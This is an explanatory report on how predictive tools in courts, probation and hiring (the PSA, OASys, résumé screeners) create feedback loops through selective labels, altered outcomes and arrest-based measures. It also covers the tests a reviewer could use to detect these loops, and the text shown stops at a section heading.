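# Who should check predictive systems in courts and hiring for feedback problems, and what skills the work requires

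## What is a feedback problem, and how does it arise in courts and hiring?

Courts, prisons and employers use predictive systems to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, whether a prisoner will offend again after release, or how well an applicant would do a job. Some are scoring forms that a clerk could fill in by hand, and others are software trained on thousands of past cases. People act on the estimates, and their actions affect the information that the same organisation collects next.

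The clearest case is hiring, where an employer learns how well people work only from those it hired. Suppose it screens applications with a model trained on its own staff records, and the model gives low scores to people without a university degree. The employer hires almost none of them, so next year's records contain almost nothing about how such people perform, and a model retrained on those records will keep scoring them low. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this pattern censoring. They point out that the low scores may be correct, but nobody can find out because the employer never observes the work of the people it turned away. Researchers say data have selective labels when they include outcomes only for people an organisation selected, such as those it hired or released.

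A feedback problem is an error or bias that a predictive system's past decisions create, preserve or hide by changing the people, records or data the system later relies on. These decisions include those a judge or recruiter makes after seeing the system's score. The judge or recruiter may overrule the score, but as long as it influences some decisions, it also influences the later data.

### The systems in use

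The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a prominent example in American courts of a risk assessment tool, a scoring method that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. Judges consult it when they decide whether and on what conditions to release someone before trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) helps courts adopt the tool, and its guide *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors used, which include age, pending charges, earlier convictions, missed court dates and earlier sentences to incarceration. Each factor carries a fixed number of points. The totals convert to a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1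 to 6 for a new arrest, and a flag for violence.

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists another 148 counties and cities, from Los Angeles County, with ten million people, to Harding County, New Mexico, with 657. The latest adoptions were in 2026. The PSA is one of many pretrial tools. An older database, *National Landscape*, tracked all kinds of them in more than 1,000 American counties.

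Prisons and probation services score people too. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*, a 2017 survey answered by 43 American states, asked about tools for planning programmes in jails and prisons, informing parole decisions, and setting supervision levels after release. In England and Wales, staff use the Offender Assessment System (OASys) both in custody and in the community. They completed 476,474 assessments in the year to 12 January 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025), and the database held about 7.1 million, often several for one person. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, class OASys as statistical scoring rather than AI, and note that a new system, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, is due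 to replace it during 2026. Probation services also use language models to search case notes and summarise meetings, but so far not to predict reoffending.

Estimates of AI use in hiring depend heavily on the question asked. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM surveyed human resources professionals, whose American association it is, in December 2025. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Use in human resources was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, MyPerfectResume's survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, put use in hiring decisions at 73%. SHRM's figure is the safer guide to what organisations have adopted, because MyPerfectResume sells résumé services and the managers it surveyed may have counted chatbots they used on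 their own initiative. But SHRM's 27% includes interview scheduling and extracting text from résumés, which don't rank applicants, so the share of employers that use AI to score applicants is probably lower.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes several kinds of tools that score applicants: platforms that match candidates with openings, software that analyses résumés, questionnaires used to predict job performance, and systems that transcribe and analyse recorded interviews. An applicant may pass through several of these before a recruiter reads the application.

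### Five routes back into the system

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, drew on 24 earlier papers to classify the ways a decision can affect the system that informed it. They divide the process into parts: a person's real characteristics, the measured features that stand in for them, the model that turns those features into a prediction, the decision someone makes, and the later outcome, which may go into the data for the next version of the model. A feedback loop exists whenever the decision changes one of the other parts.

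The employer in the opening example has a model loop because its decisions control which cases enter the data used to train or test the model. Courts create the same problem when they detain people before trial. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or be arrested while on release, so a tool rebuilt from court records is based on outcomes for the people judges released.

In an outcome loop, the decision changes the outcome that the system is supposed to predict, and the changed outcome then goes back into training or testing. Hyatt and Barnes ran a trial that shows how this can happen, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision*. High-risk probationers under intensive supervision had more office contacts, home visits and drug tests than a control group. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, reports that after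 a year 29% of the intensively supervised group had had a hearing for technical violations (breaches of the supervision rules rather than new crimes), compared with 12.4% of the control group. In the same period, 67.6% of the intensively supervised group had spent time in the local jail, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The two groups did not differ significantly in new charges.

So whether a loop arises depends on what the agency counts as failure. If it counts violations or returns to custody, closer supervision will supply some of the evidence that the high scores were right. If it counts only new charges, this trial gives no sign of a loop. In hiring, a loop could arise if a manager gives someone hired despite a low score less training and duller work. The person would then perform worse for that reason, and the data would record the low score as a correct prediction. Brookings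 makes a related point that models that predict performance reviews or salary may treat the effects of the workplace as the worker's competence.

A feature loop changes what the system measures about a person without changing the person. There is good evidence for this in courts. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used the random assignment of cases to bail judges in American courts. Some judges detain more readily than others, so whether similar defendants are jailed or sent home depends partly on luck. Detention raised the probability of conviction, mainly because more people pleaded guilty, and had no net effect on future crime. Convictions add points on all three PSA outcomes, and a sentence to incarceration adds more on the scale for new arrests. Together, these findings imply that a person detained by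 one judge can return years later with a higher score than an identical person released by another, without being any more likely to offend. The study did not test the PSA itself, and its estimates apply to defendants on whom judges would disagree, but a score is also most likely to change the decision in those cases. The equivalent in hiring is a gap on a résumé. A rejected applicant spends longer out of work, and a model that rewards continuous employment scores the next application lower.

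Sometimes the decision changes the person, which Pagan and colleagues call an individual loop. Dobbie and Yang (2021) report that detention before trial makes defendants nearly 10 percentage points less likely to work in the formal labour market, again among those on whom judges disagree. The PSA has no employment factor, so a lost job cannot raise a PSA score directly, but it can raise the score on any tool that treats unemployment as a risk. In hiring, an applicant turned away from a first job never gains the experience that would improve their score with the next employer. This loop is awkward to argue about because the later score may be accurate. The applicant does have less experience, partly because of an earlier score.

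Decisions can also change who comes before the system, which is called a sampling loop. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo (2017), in *Leaning Out*, found that women are less likely than men to consider another job with an employer that has rejected them. They studied executive recruitment, where people did the rejecting, but rejection by software seems unlikely to be more encouraging. This difference does not automatically change the pool of applicants. Fernandez-Mateo and colleagues (2023), in *Reject and resubmit*, built a formal model of when the difference in reapplying reduces women's presence. Courts have a sampling loop too. The intensively supervised probationers in Hyatt and Barnes's trial came back for hearings more often than the control group, so a court that scores people at such hearings will see a disproportionate number of those it has already scored as high-risk.

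People also react to a system on purpose. Brookings mentions two companies, JobScan and VMock, that help applicants tailor their résumés to screening software. The Ministry of Justice refused to release the OASys manual partly because people who knew the criteria might adapt their answers to get lower scores. Pagan and colleagues treat such reactions as special cases of the feature loop, where only the measurement improves, or of the individual loop, where the person acquires the skill that the system rewards. An employer would rather a rejected applicant learn to program than learn only which words to put on a résumé.

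Feedback loops can reduce bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a feature loop on a video platform that began by understating one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of recommendations brought in accurate new information about what the users wanted, and after 50,000 steps the understatement had almost disappeared. A model loop in the same set of simulations also corrected itself eventually, but much more slowly for the group with lower scores, and only because random noise let a few of its members through. Courts and employers differ from a video platform in many ways, including how long they wait for an outcome, so the simulation shows only that such improvement is possible. In courts and hiring, too, it would require accurate new information about the people whom the system scored wrongly. The PSA allows for a little of this. It counts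 a missed court date towards the new-arrest score for only two years, so a released defendant who keeps every appointment can see that score fall.

### Fixed tables, retrained models and language models

Not every system has all five loops. According to Pagan and colleagues, a system has no model loop if its retraining does not depend on the decisions. The other loops depend on whether anyone uses the outcomes again.

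| Loop | Fixed points table | Model retrained on new cases | General language model screening résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absent until someone tests or revises the table on selected cases | Present if new data cover only selected people | Absent unless past hires enter its training or instructions |
| Outcome | Absent until outcomes enter a test or revision | Present if decisions affect the outcomes | Absent unless performance records enter its training or instructions |
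| Feature | Present | Present | Present |
| Individual | Present | Present | Present |
| Sampling | Present | Present | Present |

The PSA is a fixed points table. The Arizona Courts' *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) explains that courts must keep the definitions of factors and outcomes that the PSA's researchers used. A busy year in one county does not change the points. A fixed table can still be subject to feedback, because the criminal records it scores grow partly through earlier decisions. The model loop can also arise when an evaluator checks the table against the outcomes of released defendants only.

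A retrained model is vulnerable to every kind of feedback loop, and frequent retraining leaves less time to detect one. An employer that retrains its model each month on its latest hires may exclude a group long before the first annual check.

General language models, such as those behind chatbots, are a less settled case. An employer can give such a model a job description and résumés and ask it to rank the applicants. The employer's choices do not change the model, so by Pagan and colleagues' rule there is no model loop. A loop appears when the employer adds profiles of its best current staff to the instructions, or has the model trained further on its past hires, because earlier hiring decisions determined who those people are. Applicants can also rewrite their résumés to suit the model, even if the model never changes.

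### Bias from the start and change from outside

A system can be wrong without any feedback. Brookings recounts that Amazon discovered its résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down. If a tool scores women lower before it has influenced any hires, comparing scores by sex can reveal the bias immediately.

The population can also change for reasons unrelated to the system, such as the pandemics and financial crises that Pagan and colleagues mention. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that patterns of offending in England and Wales have shifted, so the prediction tools used there need retesting to correct scores that have become inaccurate. The Ministry of Justice changed its predictor of sexual reoffending in March 2024 after such a test.

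An error is a feedback problem if it would be smaller, or easier to see, had the system's earlier decisions gone the other way. The three kinds of trouble overlap, because an initial bias or an outside shock often starts a feedback loop. Chien and colleagues simulated a lender whose first data set contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of the population. The model approved nobody from that group in any round, however often the lender retrained it. The same thing happened when the lender tightened its approval threshold once, in the first round, and when one group's characteristics were shifted in the initial data. The error started differently each time, but the lender's own refusals always kept it in place. This matters for the remedy, because new tests on current cases can deal with a changed population, but the lender would learn nothing about the people it refuses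 by testing on its current borrowers.

### Who does what, and three kinds of check

The user organisation, which EU law calls the deployer, is the court, agency or employer that uses a predictive system in its decisions. The vendor, which EU law calls the provider, is the company or body that builds or supplies the system. With the PSA, each controls part of the process. Arnold Ventures set the points and, according to APPR, binds every site to its terms of use, but each local court system writes its own release conditions matrix, the policy that matches scores to conditions of release. The points don't determine by themselves who is detained, so much of the feedback begins in the part that the user organisation controls. A large company that builds its own hiring software, as Amazon did, is both vendor and user organisation.

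Within the user organisation, a frontline reviewer is the judge, officer or recruiter who sees one score and decides one case. A system-level reviewer is a person or team that examines many decisions together and can have the system changed or stopped. In SHRM's survey, 56% of human resources professionals said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments, so employers may well lack system-level reviewers.

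A validation study, one of three kinds of check that recur in law and practice, tests how well a tool's scores match later outcomes in a given population. According to APPR's *PSA Research*, such studies also examine accuracy by race and gender. But in the Clearinghouse's 2017 scan, 58% of the tools that states had purchased had not been validated on the local population.

A bias audit compares a system's results across groups defined by attributes such as sex and race, usually at one point in time. It often uses the selection rate, which is the share of a group that the system selects, and the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. A feedback review examines over time whether a system's decisions are distorting its own data, scores or outcomes.

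An invented example shows how a bias audit can miss a problem that a feedback review could find. In its first year, an employer's screening tool passes 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.5, so a bias audit would flag the tool. Many of the rejected women do not apply again, and other women are discouraged when they hear about it. In the third year, 20 of 100 men pass, but only 40 women apply, of whom 8 pass. Both selection rates are now 20% and the impact ratio is 1.0, although fewer women pass than in the first year. A feedback reviewer would compare the two years and investigate why 60 fewer women applied.

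## Why can a system pass its validation study and still have a feedback problem?

A validation study can cover only people whose outcomes the organisation knows. Where the data have selective labels, the system's earlier decisions helped choose those people. Even a study with outcomes for everyone can mislead if the decisions changed the outcomes or if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what the court or employer cares about.

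### Capable applicants who leave no trace

Suppose two groups of applicants, A and B, each contain 100 people, and 60 in each group could do the job well. An employer's screening system selects 50 people from A, 40 of them capable, and 10 from B, 9 of them capable. The employer hires everyone the system selects and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B | Does the employer know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | Yes |
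| Hired | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Hired and successful | 40 (80% of hires) | 9 (90% of hires) | Yes |
| Rejected but capable | 20 | 51 | No |
| Judged correctly | 70 | 48 | No |

A validation study of the 60 hires would find that the system picks good workers from both groups and does slightly better with B. Among all applicants, though, it does much worse with B, where it judged fewer than half correctly. It rejected 51 people who could have done the job, and because they never worked there, the employer has no record that would show these mistakes.

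A bias audit would at least flag the difference in selection rates, which are 50% and 10%, an impact ratio of 0.2. But the ratio doesn't show the cause. If only 40 people in A and 9 in B could do the job, and the system selected them all, the employer would have the same hires, the same success rates and the same ratio. The higher success rate among B's hires is a hint that the system held B's applicants to a higher standard, but it could equally mean that B had a few outstanding candidates and no other suitable ones.

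Some fairness measures cannot detect a gap between groups in such data. One common measure, equality of opportunity, requires capable people in each group to have the same chance of selection. In the example, the chances are 67% in A and 15% in B. But among the people hired, every capable person was selected, so the employer would calculate 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured this way is zero whatever the system does.

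As with the applicants without degrees, retraining on the hires doesn't help. The new data contain only ten people from B, so the retrained model's predictions for the other 90 depend on an assumption, either that they resemble similar people hired from A or that their old low scores were right. The employer can't tell from the hires' records which assumption is better. To learn about the 51, it would need outcomes for some of the people it normally rejects.

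Retraining can even make matters worse, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo showed in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). Their proof uses an artificial population in which everyone would succeed but only one person in ten has a certain feature. The model gives the feature a weight between zero and some maximum, and accepts people whose score reaches a threshold. If outcomes were known for everyone, retraining would set the weight to zero and the model would accept everyone. But if the weight starts anywhere above zero, the model accepts only the tenth who have the feature. They all succeed, so retraining on their outcomes alone pushes the weight to its maximum. This happens even though nobody in the population changes their behaviour in response to the model. The proof assumes a strict cut-off, however, and an employer that sometimes hires people with low scores would get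 some of the missing outcomes.

A system with a feedback problem can score higher than a better system when each is tested on the data it collected. Chien and colleagues found this with their simulated lender, which never approved anyone from one group. They compared its model with that of a lender that had started with representative data, using a standard measure called AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who would succeed above a random person who would fail. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the lenders' own data, the first lender's model scored 0.811 and the comparison model scored 0.795. On an unbiased sample of the population, the first scored 0.660 and the comparison model scored 0.756.

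Selective labels also make it hard to compare a system with its possible replacement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made small loans. D'Amour could check repayment when the loan officers had approved someone the software would have refused, but not when they had refused someone the software would have approved, because no loan had been made. An employer considering a system that would hire 30 more people from B would similarly have no record of how those people perform in the job.

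In courts, the missing outcomes are those of detained defendants, which is why *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate selective labels. Validation studies normally leave these people out. They typically follow people released in one jurisdiction for a year or two and compare re-arrest rates at different scores, according to *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020). Like the employer, a court that detains 51 people who would have returned for trial does not find out that it was wrong about them.

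The missing cases can also make a court tool look worse than it is. D'Amour notes that people deciding cases may rely on things that nobody records. Suppose judges release high-scoring defendants only when they see a good reason to, such as a parent in the courtroom who promises to bring the defendant back. Those defendants will do better than high scorers in general, and the tool will seem to have overestimated their risk.

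### How identical people drift apart

Laufer is mainly concerned with organisations that score the same person many times. Probation services do this, as does the US Bureau of Prisons, which rescores prisoners with a tool called PATTERN. Laufer imagines a parole officer who uses a risk score at each meeting to decide on restrictions. A high score leads to a curfew, the curfew makes it harder to find work, and being out of work makes a violation more likely by the next meeting.

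Laufer models this with Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one blue ball and one red ball, and each assessment is a random draw. Blue stands for a high-risk classification and red for a low-risk one. After each draw, the ball goes back with k more of the same colour. The person's score is the share of blue balls, which is the probability that the next classification will be high-risk.

The score starts at 1/2. With k = 1, one high-risk classification makes two of the three balls blue and raises the score to 2/3. A second makes three of the four balls blue and raises the score to 3/4. If the first classification had been low-risk, the score would have fallen to 1/3. Each draw matters less as the urn fills, so the score eventually settles. The final value is random, and the early draws influence it most.

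A larger k means stronger feedback. Laufer takes the long-run result from Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. For an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the final scores follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/k.

| Feedback | Score after one high-risk classification | Where scores settle | Share between 0.4 and 0.6 | Share below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
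|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (k = 0.1) | 0.52 | Close to 0.5 | 63% | Almost none |
| Medium (k = 1) | 0.67 | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Strong (k = 10) | 0.92 | Mostly near 0 or 1 | 4% | 81% |

Everyone in the table starts with a score of 1/2. With strong feedback, about four in five end up almost certain to get one classification or the other.

But the average score never moves. From 1/2, half the people go up to 2/3 and half go down to 1/3, so the average is still 1/2. The same holds at every later step. If an urn contains n balls and a share p of them are blue, it has pn blue balls. The next draw adds k blue balls with probability p, which is kp on average. The expected new share is (pn + kp)/(n + k), which equals p. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the same result for Pólya's urn in general.

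A validation study would find nothing wrong with such a process. If the parole officer's high-risk classifications follow actual violations, the scores are calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same rate of the predicted outcome, whatever their group. For example, three quarters of the people with a score of 3/4 will commit a violation before the next meeting. The scores also become better at telling people apart as the years pass, because the tool's own classifications have made people more different, and the study would count this as better performance.

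The same process could shape early careers, since each job can improve an applicant's score with the next employer. Two graduates with identical degrees may end up with very different careers because one was unlucky with a first application.

Laufer also claims that even a very small bias can amplify over repeated decisions until group differences become visible. The basic urn does not support this. If one group starts at an average of 0.55 and another at 0.50, both averages stay the same, so the gap remains 0.05. Laufer's published simulations cannot test this claim because every defendant in them starts at 1/2 and they contain no groups.

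Laufer gives the derivation in a longer thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (2020), and accepts that an initial gap persists without growing. To make the groups diverge, the thesis adds a bias of 0.01 against Black defendants at every assessment. Their scores then move towards 1 and those of white defendants towards 0. If both groups start at 1/2, the average gap is just under 0.10 after ten reassessments and just under 0.40 after fifty. Ten separate additions of 0.01 also come to 0.10, so the feedback keeps each addition from fading but doesn't amplify it.

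Validation still has a serious problem, because a bias of 0.01 is very hard to see in one round. A study would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference between two rates near 50%. One New Jersey validation study that Laufer cites had 975 people in total.

Laufer calls the urn results purely theoretical, and real tools differ from the urn in ways that could make feedback weaker or stronger. Some missed court dates stop counting on the PSA after two years, whereas balls never leave the urn. But a release doesn't remove PSA points for an earlier conviction, while a red ball offsets a blue one. A tool with that imbalance could raise the average score as well as spread scores further apart.

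The thesis does contain some evidence from real cases. In 6,215 cases from Philadelphia, each extra day of a maximum prison sentence was associated with 0.13 more days of new prison sentences by two years after the earliest release date. The comparison controls for adult criminal records and current charges, but not for juvenile records or other information that only the judge had. Judges may have given longer sentences to people who were more likely to come back, so this is weak evidence that the longer sentences caused the later ones. The later sentences of Black and white defendants also differed, but by too little to rule out chance.

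### When feedback runs away

Predictive policing software, which sends officers where it predicts crime, can behave differently. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) also uses an urn, but the colours of the balls stand for areas of a city. The ball drawn each day determines where officers go, and a new ball enters the urn only if they discover a crime there.

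Suppose officers discover a crime on 60% of their visits to the north of a city and 50% of their visits to the south. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for the two areas, about 55% of the new balls will be for the north. Once the north has 55% of the balls, it gets 59% of the new ones. Its share keeps rising, and in the end the officers go only to the north, even though the south has five sixths as much crime.

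The difference is in what adds a ball. In Laufer's urn, every draw adds one, so on average blue balls make up the same share of the added balls as of the urn. In the policing urn, only a discovery adds one, and discoveries are more frequent in one area, so the mix shifts a little further toward that area each round. The repeated bias of 0.01 in Laufer's thesis has the same effect. In the policing model, a small real difference in crime is enough to cause the shift, even without bias. If the two areas had equal crime rates, the shares would settle at random levels, as Laufer's scores do.

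Crime reports from residents slow the process, because people also report crimes in areas where there are no officers. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports cannot stop the process entirely, but that correcting the data given to the software can. These results come from a model and do not establish that any police force has ended up in this position.

Courts and employers may or may not have such a tilt. A court tool that counts technical violations probably does, as Hyatt and Barnes's trial of intensive supervision suggests. In hiring, the tilt could favour the group that the system underrates. In the example of A and B, an employer that divided the next 60 jobs in proportion to this year's successes would give B 11 jobs instead of 10. B's share would grow very slowly at that rate, and the employer would still have learned nothing about the 51 capable people it rejected.

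### Arrest as a measure of offending

Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but many crimes go undetected, so most risk assessment tools predict arrest instead. If police watch some areas more closely than others, people who behave the same way will have different records.

Good evidence shows that enforcement differs by race. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used more than 19 million location readings from Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers going at the same speed. Citations are less serious than arrests, but the study is unusual in measuring what people did as well as how police responded. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) followed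 nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.27% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, even after the researchers controlled for population density, social conditions and crime.

*Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) recounts a dispute over what caused racial disparities in Seattle drug arrests. One group of researchers found that race-neutral factors could not explain the disparities. Another group replied that they could result from sending more officers to areas with more crime. A risk assessment tool has the same problem whichever group is right, because three arrests in a heavily policed area indicate less offending than three arrests elsewhere.

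*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows how this can make the worse tool score better in a validation study. If two people have three arrests each and only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and crimes worse, as long as the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved when this happens and illustrated it with 25,918 felony cases from one American county, using simulated offending because nobody had data on the real offending.

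In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how much bias using arrest data could hide. They scored people arrested in Harris County, Texas, on two of the PSA's scales, a pretrial tool from Virginia, and a reconviction scale from England and Wales. Black people scored higher than white people of similar age and sex with similar arrest records, but only by 0.5 to 2.8% of each scale's range. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to arrest, and added simulated offences to the records. When they compared people with similar offending in these fuller records, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0%. The larger figures depend on the simulation, and Harris County's arrest patterns may differ from the national ones.

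Arrest data do not always exaggerate offending by Black people. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 American states. For assault and robbery, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests per offence in places where more of the offenders were Black. For murder and rape, the rates were similar once the researchers allowed for differences between states. The error can go either way, depending on the offence and the place, so no single correction would suit every tool.

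Tool designers can reduce the problem by predicting only arrests for violence, where police have less discretion than over drugs or traffic. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the use of re-arrest as a human decision and notes that violent arrests are more meaningful but provide less data to learn from. Fogliato and colleagues' results suggest that even these arrests measure violence unevenly.

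A poor measure becomes a feedback problem through the outcome loop, when earlier scores influence whom officers watch or how harshly managers rate an employee's work. A measure can be poor without this loop, since arrests would be uneven even if courts used no risk assessment tool.

Researchers have observed several parts of this process, including convictions that result from detention, violations found through closer supervision, and unequal enforcement, but the complete loop remains mostly theoretical. Laufer, Ensign and colleagues, and Chien and colleagues used models or simulations to follow decisions over many rounds. None of them tracked a working court or hiring tool long enough to see its decisions change its later scores.

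## Which tests can detect a feedback problem?

A feedback problem can involve people missing from the data, altered outcomes or altered records, and no single test covers all three. Some tests use only records that a court or employer already has, while others require outcomes for people it would normally detain or reject.

| Method | Data needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Map and log | Documents about the system, dates of versions and policy changes | Where feedback could occur, and when it could have started |
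| Tracking by group | Scores, decisions and group membership over several years, with outcomes for calibration | Changes in who applies, who passes and how well scores fit |
| Outcome test | Outcomes for people who only just passed | A higher standard for one group |
| Comparison of strict and lenient judges | Many cases, assigned to judges or recruiters almost at random | Likely outcomes of people who usually have none |
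| Trial of rejected candidates | Outcomes for some people below the cut-off | Capable people whom the system rejects |
| Random scores | Outcomes for similar people with different scores | Whether the score changes the outcome |

Economists developed several of these methods for other purposes. Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that agencies did not yet routinely use such tools before deploying algorithms on a large scale.

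### A map and a log

The reviewer first looks for Pagan and colleagues' five loops in the system. For each input to the score, the reviewer asks whether an earlier decision could have changed it. For example, detention can lead to a conviction. For each outcome used to test or retrain the system, the reviewer asks whose outcomes are missing and whether the decision changed the outcomes that were recorded. The reviewer should also account for people who stop applying, or come back more often, because of past decisions.

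It helps to write down whether each loop is likely to make predictions come true or prevent them from coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that affect what they predict, distinguishes these as self-fulfilling and self-negating loops. Suppose a probation service gives everyone whom a risk tool scores highly a place on a treatment programme, and the programme works. Fewer of them will offend, so the tool will seem to have exaggerated their risk. If the service retrained the tool on these outcomes, similar people might get lower scores and lose places they still need.

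The log records the date of each version, the period its training data cover, the definition of success, and every change to the cut-off or release policy. It should start on the first day of use, because feedback may become visible only much later. In a simulation by Chien and colleagues, a lender shut out a group by tightening its approval threshold. The lender's model then had an AUC of 0.790 on its own data, while the true figure was 0.638. A reviewer could not have identified the threshold change from the accuracy figures.

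Keeping old versions of a model helps reviewers tell whether a change in its results came from retraining or from a change in the applicants. Suppose an employer moves its job advertisements to a new website in January and retrains its model in February, and the selection rate for women drops in March. The reviewer can score the March applicants with the January model. If that model's selection rate for women also drops, the applicants have probably changed. If it doesn't, the retraining is the more likely cause.

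A map shows where feedback could happen, but not how much there is. It can also miss feedback that the people who draw it don't know about. For example, a vendor may keep its training data secret, or the human resources department may not know that managers look up new employees' scores.

### Selection rates and calibration over time

To track a system, the reviewer counts the applicants, selections and successes in each group for every period, and compares the periods. Selection rates are the easiest to calculate. As Valdrighi and colleagues note, they do not depend on outcomes, so an organisation can calculate them correctly even when it knows the outcomes only for people it selected. The reviewer should report the number of applicants alongside these rates, since a fall in the number of women applying can make the impact ratio look better.

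A reviewer who tests for a difference every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the months are independent. Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor submits cases from a fixed pool to a system one at a time, and stops when the evidence is strong enough to decide whether the system meets a fairness limit. It works even when the vendor reveals only the decisions. The method examines one version of a system, so a reviewer checking for feedback would repeat it for each new version. Using the same pool each time would isolate changes in the model, but would not show changes in who applies.

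The reviewer also checks calibration every year. Ludwig and Mullainathan show that the PSA in Kentucky was miscalibrated by race, with white defendants having the higher crime rate at some scores and Black defendants at others. They add that missing outcomes for detained defendants complicate the test. A change in calibration may therefore mean that the tool has become less accurate, or only that judges have begun to release different people.

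One response is to train a second model to fill in the missing outcomes, as Valdrighi and colleagues do. The result depends on that model's assumptions. In the example of groups A and B, 80% of the hires from A and 90% of those from B succeeded. If the employer assumed that rejected applicants were like the hires from their own group, it would estimate that it had turned away 40 capable people from A and 81 from B, when the real numbers are 20 and 51. Without any assumption, the employer knows only that between 40 and 90 of A's 100 applicants were capable, and between 9 and 99 of B's.

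Averages can also miss feedback that drives individuals apart. In Laufer's urn model, the average score never changes, but with medium feedback the standard deviation of scores rises from 0 to 0.17 after one classification and eventually to 0.29. A reviewer of a probation or prison tool should therefore follow the same people through repeated assessments and chart how far their scores diverge. A widening spread is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove feedback, because scores may also diverge as the tool detects more of the real differences between people.

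### Outcome tests and people at the threshold

An outcome test checks whether an organisation holds one group to a higher standard. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the success rates of marginal people, those who only just passed, from each group. If the standard is the same for everyone, these rates should be equal. If marginal people from one group succeed more often, the organisation has probably demanded more of that group.

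Comparing everyone who passed instead can be misleading, although the averages are easy to calculate. In the example, 90% of B's hires succeeded, compared with 80% of A's. A higher standard for B could produce that gap, but so could an identical standard. Suppose the employer rejects anyone with less than a 70% chance of success, and every hire is either strong, with a 95% chance, or borderline, with a 70% chance.

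| | Strong hires | Borderline hires | Expected successes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 30 | 19 + 21 = 40 | 80% |
| Group B | 8 | 2 | 7.6 + 1.4 = 9 | 90% |

B's average is higher only because fewer of its hires are borderline. Comparing averages can also fail to reveal a real difference in standards. If the employer had required an 80% chance from B, and all ten hires from B had exactly that, both groups would average 80% even though B faced a higher standard.

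A reviewer can find marginal cases in a scoring system by looking at people just above the cut-off, but such cases are harder to find when judges decide. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used differences between judges who received similar cases. The marginal defendants are those whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would detain. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, marginal Black defendants had lower re-arrest rates than marginal white defendants, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a higher standard.

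The test needs many marginal people, but group B has only two in the example. It also assumes that the recorded outcome measures success equally well for both groups. If managers underrate the work of B's hires, an employer could hold B's applicants to a higher standard and still pass the test.

A good result on an outcome test also does not mean that the system treats capable people equally. Suppose the system cannot tell the 90 rejected applicants from B apart, so it gives each of them a 57% chance of success. That estimate is correct on average and below the 70% standard, so an outcome test would find nothing wrong, even though 51 of the 90 could do the job. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) explains that outcome tests cannot detect accurate statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker relies on correct information about a group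 and so treats equally qualified individuals differently. To find the 51, a reviewer has to learn about people well below the threshold.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges
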